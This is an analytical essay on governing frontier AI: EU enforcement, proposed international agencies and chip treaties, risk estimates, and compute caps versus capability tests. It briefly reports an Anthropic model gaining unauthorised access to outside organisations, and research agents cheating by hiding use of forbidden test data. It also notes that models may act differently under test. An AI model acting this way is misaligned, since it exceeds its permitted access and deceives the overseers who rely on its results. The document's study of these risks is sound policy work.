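The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, discussed the requests publicly in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links them to the Hugging Face break-in and to a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.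 OpenAI and Anthropic had both volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Such requests are a modest step, but companies have a legal duty to answer them, which neither the summits nor the institutes' network can impose.

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that a Commission spokesman went further in September and publicly raised the option of a recall. But Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents at all. The Act covers models that companies place on the European market, so a model that does harm during a company's own tests may fall outside it.

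The AI Office is also small for the job. Its evaluation unit has 36 people to assess models from some of the richest companies in the world (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### Certifying countries

Two academic designs would give an international body something to withhold from those who ignore its rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that certifies countries. It would write minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. The regulators would deal with companies directly. International rules for aviation and shipping work in a similar way, as does the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes black and grey lists of countries with weak money-laundering controls.

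Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence that a certified country might issue:

- for each frontier model above a compute threshold, with 10^24 FLOP as the example;
- for companies that train models with large amounts of compute;
- for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips, which would have to turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

The first threshold, 10^24 FLOP, is also the cap in the MIRI draft. The govern-up framework starts to require paperwork and tests at the level where the MIRI draft forbids nearly all training.

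Countries would want the certificate because certified countries would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified ones, and could also stop selling them chips. In a stronger version, a country could earn its certificate only by writing these restrictions into its own law. Governments are often slow to punish a country that breaks an agreement, since each would rather leave it to another. Under this rule, the punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to act together to prevent it.

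Trager and colleagues concede that the stronger version would be harder to negotiate. It could also unravel if one large market left and others followed. Software crosses borders more easily than cargo, so an import ban would need new methods of control. Powerful states might use inspections to spy on each other's companies. Partly for this reason, the design keeps foreign inspectors out of companies unless the country concerned invites the organisation to monitor them, as a small state without a capable regulator might.

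The plan covers only civilian AI, so the organisation would have no authority over a model that a government trained for its army or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues accept this because private companies do most frontier development and military agreements would take longer. The exemption would become a larger problem if governments moved their most advanced projects into the military to escape the rules.

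### An agency for AI and a treaty for chips

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards for frontier AI, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. The agency would examine particular companies and computing clusters, and its auditors might eventually enter data centres. The organisation Trager proposes would mostly assess governments, though Belfield regards the difference as one of degree.

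A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would pressure countries to comply. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had found non-compliant. The treaty could start with few members, since the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A country could not easily protect itself by stockpiling, because new generations of chips soon outperform old ones. The restriction would also not affect ordinary electronics, since Belfield estimates that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip.

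The agency would grow out of the existing institutes and summits. The institutes would test new models and agree on methods, and the summits would turn those methods into common safeguards. Monitoring would begin with simple checks on whether companies had published what they promised, and inspections would come last. Belfield points out that the IAEA also started small, and that its model agreement on inspections came only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding in 1957. This precedent is only partly encouraging for AI, because if algorithms improve as fast as the MIRI draft assumes, the agency would be inspecting a very different technology after a delay of that length.

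Belfield acknowledges other weaknesses. Controls on chips encourage smuggling and might push rivals to build their own supply chains. Countries left out may resent a system that lets others have what they can't. China would probably stay outside the agency at first, because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American export controls and Western fears of espionage. Without China, the agency couldn't see what frontier developers there were doing. The plan also assumes that frontier models will continue to need enormous numbers of chips.

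Belfield's govern-up framework relied partly on a 2023 US executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A plan that builds international rules on domestic ones is vulnerable to elections in the country with the most frontier developers.

Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, agrees that an international body works best when it controls something others need. The International Monetary Fund has loans to offer, and ICANN, the organisation behind the internet's system of names, can make a website unreachable by its address. But Bayer thinks strict limits on chips or training would drive some developers underground, and instead proposes controlling APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses a model. Providers of powerful models would sign a contract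 with a treaty organisation and could lose their access keys if they broke it. This might work for AI sold as an online service, but it would do little about someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them privately.

### Advice without the power to forbid

None of these stronger designs exists, and critics of managed development focus on the measures that do. Wilkinson and colleagues write that most current efforts amount to transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and that few try to constrain the development of frontier capabilities. They don't think better summits or clearer principles would solve this. In their view, the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspections that expose confidential weights. The EU is an exception, though mainly for companies that want to sell there.

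Supporters reply that binding rules first need shared tests and trusted experts. Governments disagree about how dangerous the next models will be, and Belfield argues that each government will find a result harder to dismiss if institutes in several countries run the same evaluation and reach it. Once the institutes agree on the best way to test for a danger and their national regulators adopt it, they have in effect created an international standard.

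Wilkinson and colleagues are more pessimistic but reach a similar conclusion. They expect serious rules only after a crisis, as when the Chernobyl disaster led to international nuclear safety norms and the 2008 financial crash led to the Basel III banking rules. They conclude from their case studies that governments respond best to a crisis when they can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring systems. They therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance and to give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies that goes beyond advice.

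This is a good argument for having the institutes. A shutdown treaty would need them too, since the MIRI draft relies on people who can examine a model and whose findings both Washington and Beijing would believe. The argument gives less reason to expect that the institutes will acquire real authority. The IAEA was based on a treaty from the start, while the institutes' network has no treaty and has narrowed its stated purpose to measurement.

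Preparing for a crisis also helps only if governments can still act afterwards. They probably could after a large cyberattack or a financial failure, but they might not after losing control of a superintelligence. Anyone who takes that danger seriously will want the institutes to be able to stop a model during its development. Scholefield and colleagues would give them that power by treaty.

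## How the choice depends on estimates of risk and the cost of delay

A halt would postpone the benefits of more advanced AI along with its dangers. Two people who agree on how a treaty would work can therefore still disagree about whether to sign it, because they expect different things from the technology. A simple inequality shows which expectations matter. A halt is better when:

(p − q) · L > B · T

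Here p is the chance of catastrophe if development continues under management, and q is the chance under a halt. L is the loss in a catastrophe, B is the benefit forgone in each year of the halt, and T is the halt's length in years. q isn't zero, because a state might evade the treaty or developers might rush when the halt ended.

The numbers in the example below are illustrative, not anyone's estimates. The example measures everything in lives and assumes that advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, about a sixth of the current total.

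| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of catastrophe under management | 10% | 3% |
| q, chance of catastrophe under a halt | 4% | 2% |
| L, lives lost in a catastrophe | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| B, lives forgone per year of halt | 10 million | 10 million |
| T, length of the halt | 20 years | 20 years |
| (p − q) · L | 480 million | 80 million |
| B · T | 200 million | 200 million |
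| Better choice | Halt | Managed development |

The columns differ only in the two probabilities, yet they give opposite answers. The longest justified halt is (p − q) · L divided by B, which is 48 years in the first column and 8 in the second. The benefit matters just as much. If advanced AI could prevent all of the roughly 62 million deaths that occur each year, the longest justified halt would be less than eight years even with the first column's probabilities.

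### What experts estimate

The best-known risk estimates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they invited researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues to take a paid survey, and 2,778 people, about 15%, responded. In one question, respondents assumed that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. Of those who answered, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median was 5% and the mean 9%. On three questions directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment, between 41% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance.

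Scher and colleagues argue from a 10% chance of extinction, which is a common estimate among researchers but twice their median answer to the main survey question. The same researchers showed little enthusiasm for stopping. Asked what speed of progress over five years would make them most optimistic, only 5% chose "much slower", while 30% chose "somewhat slower" and 39% wanted faster progress.

These researchers are experts on AI, not on forecasting, and Grace and colleagues found that wording changed their answers a great deal. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but put the same chance for every occupation at 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same event. Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked a version of one extinction question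 before the event, gave an average answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. People who choose to attend a talk on extinction are probably more worried than most.

A newer survey comes closer to providing the estimates required for the inequality. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts. In May and June 2026, it asked for the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, which is roughly the world that a lasting halt aims for.

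The gap of eight percentage points is therefore a rough estimate of p − q, because the experts were not judging a treaty, and a world where progress happens to be slow has no cheating or rushed restart. The definition of catastrophe also does not specify the size of the loss. With the illustrative benefit of 10 million lives a year, an eight-point gap justifies a halt of up to 64 years if the catastrophe is extinction, but only about six years if it kills a tenth of humanity.

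Expert estimates provide some evidence of how much management could reduce risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts could read one another's anonymous reasoning and revise their answers. They estimated the chance of catastrophe within five years under business as usual and with "pragmatic mitigations". For dangerous AI capabilities, the average estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% with mitigations. For misalignment, where an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, it fell by about eight percentage points to 9%.

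Saeri and colleagues set a much lower bar for catastrophe than the other estimates did, counting a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so their percentages are less alarming than they look by comparison. They also left the mitigations vague, so one expert may have pictured strict licensing and another a few voluntary tests. The study suggests that experts expect management to remove perhaps half of the danger, but it doesn't identify which measures would do so.

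### The case for a halt

Scher and colleagues' argument depends on four claims: superintelligence may come soon, nobody knows how to make it safe, the loss would be irreversible, and managed development would not stop it in time.

The claim about timing is probably the easiest of the four to defend. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research fall between 2028 and 2033. They fear that AI systems could then build much stronger successors within months or a few years. Their argument requires only a real chance of such a fast transition, though a slower one would leave more time to adjust, and the median researcher in 2023 gave only a 10% chance that AI would far surpass people in every profession within two years of matching them. Forecast dates have also moved closer. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date for machines that can do every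 task moved 13 years nearer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for general human-level AI went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

The claim about safety starts from the fact that nobody writes a model's goals by hand or can read them reliably from its weights. Developers have also failed at what look like easier problems, such as stopping models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Ordinary engineering already fixes some of these faults and may fix the rest, but Scher and colleagues argue that harder problems will appear only in systems capable of preventing anyone from correcting them. The current record shows that the safety problem is unsolved but not how long a solution would take, so their draft allows for a halt lasting decades.

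In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) disputes what people infer from the irreversibility of extinction. About 170,000 people die every day, and their deaths are irreversible too. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He also thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. The usual reply is that a society can survive the deaths of its members and correct its mistakes, whereas extinction also prevents future generations from existing. If those future people count, the loss from extinction (L) becomes so large that almost any reduction in extinction risk outweighs decades of lost benefits.

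Supporters of the two governance models disagree mainly about the last claim. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, so a plan to stop at the last moment may stop development too late. Each year of waiting also lets more chips spread and makes secret state projects more likely. Some forecasters on the expert panel, however, expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a very large one occurred. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot".

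Events in 2026 give partial support to both sides. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes how the Hugging Face break-in helped to shift opinion, and how the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all backed a slowdown in September. The warning had an effect, but Martin also thinks the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without assurance that the others will too. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars. Companies that slow down voluntarily therefore have strong reasons to speed up again, unless an outside authority can stop them.

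### The case for managed development

Bostrom gives the most detailed account of what a delay would cost. Suppose people have 40 more years to live on average, and that medicine developed by a safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives the longer life expectancy whenever the chance of extinction, x, satisfies:

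(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below about 97%. The limit is this high because the assumed benefit is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%.

Waiting is more attractive when safety research reduces the risk over time. Bostrom's basic model gives the best waiting time as:

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait under the formula is about eight months. Bostrom finds that most reasonable inputs give delays of less than ten years, and that delays are longer only when the risk is very high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace.

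However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40 per year, which implies about 200 million deaths a year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people alive today will die much later. With the actual death rate, the same formula recommends waiting about 11 years instead of eight months. That is slightly too long, since the death rate would rise as the people waiting grew older, but the correction is still large enough to change the practical advice.

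Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In earlier work, Bostrom showed that very long delays could be justified if future generations count. Even for people alive today, a halt might do less harm than these models assume. The MIRI draft would permit AI for drug discovery, so B covers only the additional benefit of more general systems. Bostrom notes that new treatments would still need clinical trials. If ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing, waiting as long as 50 years could make sense.

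Another argument for continuing is that safety researchers need the real system to work on. Before it exists, they can study only weaker models and guess which methods will carry over. Bostrom expects a burst of progress in the first weeks or months after they have it, then about a year of slower but still fast work, and diminishing returns after that. He therefore thinks the best time to pause would be after developers have built the system and before they deploy it widely.

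This advice assumes that someone can halt development when the time comes. By then, a government would have to control the finished model as well as prevent new training. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer pause voluntarily, using up its lead over competitors, but acknowledges that any lead is now a few months at most. He also thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period if they were almost level. A managed system would need to prepare such an agreement well before any developer reached the stage at which it should pause.

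Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a halt could also backfire. For example, development could move to less cooperative states or into secret programmes, military exemptions could leave the work with less oversight, or a temporary ban could become permanent. Enforcement could also strengthen authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept some of these risks. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a halt by both countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They see this as a reason to make the treaty global. In the inequality, every opportunity to evade the treaty raises q and makes a halt less valuable.

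If chips and algorithms keep improving during a halt, developers could also make a sudden leap when it ends, and society would have had no practice with the systems in between. The MIRI draft's limits on research and chip production would reduce this danger but could not remove it, because much algorithmic research needs little hardware, as Barnett found. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the limits could be a single, globally monitored project that proceeds cautiously, which would make the end of the halt much like managed development.

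### Whether AI can do the safety research

If AI systems could solve the safety problem, they would weaken the case for a long halt. Leading companies have pursued the idea of using AI for this for years, and there is now some evidence that it works on a certain kind of problem.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and used the score to choose the next attempt. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen, and most of the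 gains carried over to larger models.

Twenty-eight human researchers also proposed methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the winning method was the best of about 150. Still, an agent cost around $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so developers could afford to run many agents.

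*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when research can't be reliably scored, automating it could lead people to believe a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive them. Developers can't safely release a superintelligence to see whether it misbehaves, so they have to infer its behaviour from indirect tests and combine the results into one overall judgement. If ten tests share a mistaken assumption, passing all ten proves little more than passing one. Human reviewers are unreliable at this kind of judgement, and agents trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

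The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly because of the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Even with measurable faults, they found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs they monitored, including attempts to hide the use of forbidden test data. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still matter most in producing ideas when the task is to create a benchmark, but in Chen's experiment, starting the agents from human ideas made no difference. A likely explanation is that people had already chosen what to measure, which benchmark design leaves open.

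Scher and colleagues add two objections. The first AI systems able to do this research may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also need justified confidence that the systems were aligned, or at least under control. Scher and colleagues conclude that the plan might work but would be an irresponsible gamble.

Some automated safety research could continue under a halt. Half an hour on one of Chen's chips amounts to less than 2 × 10^18 FLOP, thousands of times below the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. Existing agents could keep running experiments of that size in supervised data centres. A halt would delay better agents, whose value depends on whether anyone can check their harder work.

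### Relying on defensive technology

Governments could try to make the world harder to attack instead of limiting AI, by fixing vulnerable software and improving society's ability to withstand shocks. Scher and colleagues cite several people who want to strengthen defenders early, including Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. This approach is appealing because it preserves the benefits of AI and needs less agreement between rivals.

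Scher and colleagues support such measures but think them insufficient. Some attacks cost much less than defending against them, and biological weapons may be an example. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, attackers could have capable AI before anyone has repaired the most important systems. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has prepared for.

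This objection is stronger against relying on defence alone than against investing in it. Better defences reduce the harm from misuse under either governance model, and people can build many of them with existing AI. They offer much less protection against an uncontrolled superintelligence, which could look for weaknesses the defenders had overlooked.

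## Compute limits and capability tests as triggers for action

Governments need a way to decide when to act on a particular system, however they estimate the risk. The shutdown model bases this decision mainly on how much compute a developer plans to use for training, while the govern-up model relies more on capability evaluations.

### Why a treaty would count FLOP

Before a large training run begins, the developer has to decide how many chips to use and for how long, so an inspector can calculate the run's size in advance and refuse it. Al Ramiah and colleagues choose compute as a trigger partly for this reason and partly because it is an objective measure. They contrast AI with aviation, where engineers can calculate risks from historical data and known kinds of failure. They also considered memory speed and the speed of connections between chips, which both affect what a cluster can train,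 but found them too complex and variable for a clear trigger and would keep them for secondary checks.

A compute limit can catch harmless models because it measures the effort put into training rather than what a model can do. The same 10^24 FLOP could train a weather model or one that writes malware. Managed development also uses compute thresholds, but catching a harmless model is less serious there than under a shutdown treaty, since a developer whose model exceeds the EU's threshold only takes on extra duties.

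### How a fixed cap erodes

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Better methods and data allowed developers to train a more capable model with similar compute. Further improvements would likewise allow them to train more capable models under a fixed compute cap.

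Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. To hold capability constant, a cap that starts at C must fall after t years to:

C / g^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year (g = 3), a cap of 10^24 FLOP must fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 within three years to keep limiting the same capability. If nobody lowers the cap, a run below 10^22 FLOP will eventually match the capability of today's 10^24 FLOP run, and the MIRI draft requires no approval below 10^22. That takes ln(100) / ln(g) years, or about 4.2 years at g = 3 and 1.1 years at g = 60.

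The same arithmetic shows how long a safety margin would last. If a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP to train with today's methods, a hundred times the cap, developers could train it legally under an unchanged cap after the same 4.2 or 1.1 years.

Chips also improve, so each FLOP gets cheaper and more people can afford a training run of a given size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that automation could speed up algorithmic progress relatively early, because the work is mostly ordinary research and engineering.

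### Where the range of 3 to 60 comes from

The lower figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance in pre-training had halved about every eight months, a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, per year. The conference version gives an interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, equivalent to a factor of between 1.5 and 64 per year. The uncertainty around the lower figure alone therefore covers the whole range from 3 to 60.

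The upper figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) by Aaron Scher, a co-author of the MIRI draft. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on a composite benchmark. For each score level, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The weighted average of the slopes is about 60-fold a year, the median is 16-fold, and the slopes for individual levels range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. A commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

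Scher measured catch-up, or how fast developers can match a capability that someone has already reached. Followers have an advantage because they can distill the leader's model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the original's training compute. Catch-up is probably the right measure of how soon small developers could reproduce today's strongest models, which a shutdown treaty would leave running. It is less useful for predicting how fast anyone could surpass them.

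A third estimate falls between the other two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. They assumed that the score equals k · ln(F) + b, where F is training compute, k is the return to more compute and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, then:

g = e^(Δb / k)

Their central values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, give a factor of about 6. But k is in the exponent, so small differences in k change the factor a great deal. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Llama 2 implies a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

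In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who led both of these studies, estimates progress at 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Data on post-training compute are scarce, and developers may tune models to do well on benchmarks. Ho also suspects that much of the progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

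The table applies the formula to each estimate. The intervals use different methods and confidence levels, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Source | g | Interval for g | Equivalent of a 10^24 cap after 3 years | Years until a 10^24 capability fits under 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | None given | 2.4 × 10^23 | 9.8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 |
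| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 1 to 50 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1.0 × 10^21 | 2.0 |
| Scher, overall guess | 20 | 2 to 200 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 1.5 |
| Scher, highest result | 60 | None given | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1.1 |

The bottom row is hard to believe over three years. A single H100 performs 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP in about three hours, so a cap at that level would be impossible to enforce. Even a 10-fold gain each year seems doubtful over a long period. Ho points out that it implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart but have fairly similar designs. The high estimates are more useful for the first year or two of a treaty than for its first decade.

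### Whether a cap would slow its own erosion

Some of the measured progress may have depended on the growth in compute that a treaty would stop. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the gap came from inventions that help more as training runs grow. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. By extrapolation, they attribute 88% of the total gain, on a logarithmic scale, to two such changes: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data.

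If that is right, developers held at 10^24 FLOP would see slower progress than the historical rates suggest. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* also describes research finding that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. However, Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment above 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23. Barnett's study of past inventions also suggests that much research would continue under a cap. And a cap of 10^24 would still let developers benefit from inventions that need scale.

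A treaty therefore needs a way to revise its compute cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regular testing with a broad set of benchmarks. If a model reached a given score with less compute than its predecessors, officials would have grounds to lower the cap. This makes the compute trigger partly dependent on capability tests, so the researchers recommend a substantial safety margin until testing improves. But lowering the cap will not work indefinitely. *The Closing Window* concludes that compute-based control would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

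### More compute after training

Extra inference compute also weakens a cap on training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, reports that a tenfold increase in inference compute can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. A model trained below a legal threshold might therefore perform like one trained above it. *The Inference Gap* raises this objection to the EU's AI Act, since a developer could train a model just under the threshold for extra duties and make up the difference later with more inference.

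Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, used benchmark results to see how far this would undermine the MIRI draft. On a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed around 111,000 tokens, or fragments of text, to score 70%. Models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. (Ruiloba Portilla gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25, which doesn't match those token counts.)

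The results are moderately reassuring for a treaty. Gains from extra inference levelled off in every period studied, and models with more training scored higher at any inference budget. Extra inference also seems to be a weaker substitute for training on hard problems. On a difficult scientific coding benchmark, the larger of two OpenAI models gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller one.

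Still, inference weakens the cap further. After three years at g = 3, a run at the 10^24 cap matches one that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. If longer inference then adds the equivalent of another tenfold increase, the result is 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about half the training compute of Grok 4. Multiplying the two factors doesn't work for every estimate in the table, because Scher scored reasoning models at their highest effort and so already counted some of the gain from inference.

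The cost of long inference would discourage large-scale use, but it might not stop a criminal. Ord notes that someone seeking information about biological or chemical weapons needs good performance on only a few tasks. Developers can also let a model work for a long time, train a new one on its best answers, and repeat the process. Ruiloba Portilla finds this possibility harder to dismiss. The cost of running one standard set of benchmarks has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year, which makes such training data much cheaper to produce. The figures don't show whether companies are running the full process.

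*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) proposes covering all models above 10^26 FLOP, plus those above a lower level such as 10^24 if their post-training lets them benefit from long inference. This second threshold would do more to fix a reporting rule than to fix the MIRI draft, which already prohibits most training above 10^24.

### What a capability test can miss

A test of the finished model reflects the combined effect of its data, algorithms and training, however the developer achieved the result. If the model breaks into a test network, officials have direct evidence of a dangerous ability, which a FLOP count can't provide.

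A failure to break in is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the testers did not find the ability with the prompts, tools and inference budget they used. Ho and colleagues warn that benchmark scores depend heavily on these choices, and that test conditions often differ from those in real products. A user with better tools or more patience might succeed where the testers failed. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous capabilities can't cover kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

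Even an accurate capability test gives its result late, because a developer training a frontier model keeps many copies of its weights on different chips and saves more as training proceeds. According to *The Closing Window*, nobody has found a way to prove to another state that every copy is gone, and the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run the trained model. If a test finds a catastrophic ability after training, governments therefore have to control inference, which is harder than controlling training. Testing at intervals during training reduces the delay but doesn't remove it.

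### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations. They used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence two months later. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A regulator who had planned for steady progress would not have expected a model this capable until around November.

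Early test results partly hid the jump. Some evaluators had tested an earlier version of the model, which was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Many of the first comparisons also used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, so the better model could not score much higher. The gap became clear only after evaluators tested the April version and researchers released harder benchmarks.

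The evidence is strongest for exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Leading models had already mastered every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch AI looked at real discoveries. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

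UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The model later completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, when no other model had completed it. But as Tom Quinn reported, the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, which may be the ability that matters most to a regulator.

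This case still supports testing. Anthropic recognised the danger in time to restrict the release, and later evidence largely supported its judgement on exploits. But outsiders needed about two months and new benchmarks to settle how large the jump was. If an agreement had required several governments to accept the evidence before acting, the response could easily have taken longer.

### Stopping a safe system or passing a dangerous one

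Officials can make two mistakes with any trigger: they can stop a safe system or pass a dangerous one. How much evidence they should demand depends on what each mistake costs. If p is the probability that a system is dangerous, c the cost of stopping a safe one and L the loss from passing a dangerous one, stopping is better when:

p > c / (c + L)

If stopping a safe system is as bad as allowing a dangerous one, officials should stop a system only when it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If allowing a dangerous system is a thousand times worse, they should stop any system with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, and nearly all the systems they stop may turn out to have been safe. Scher and colleagues follow this reasoning in setting a low compute cap.

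Capability tests carry more risk of passing a dangerous system, because testers can overlook an ability and the model already exists by the time they find one. Requiring developers to prove safety shifts the risk towards failing harmless models, since developers may lack the evidence to pass. Tests can also raise false alarms when officials use them to detect sudden changes in the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues built a method that usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months in simulations, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. On real data, it found a 1.95-fold acceleration in spring 2024, just below the twofold threshold they had chosen for an alarm.

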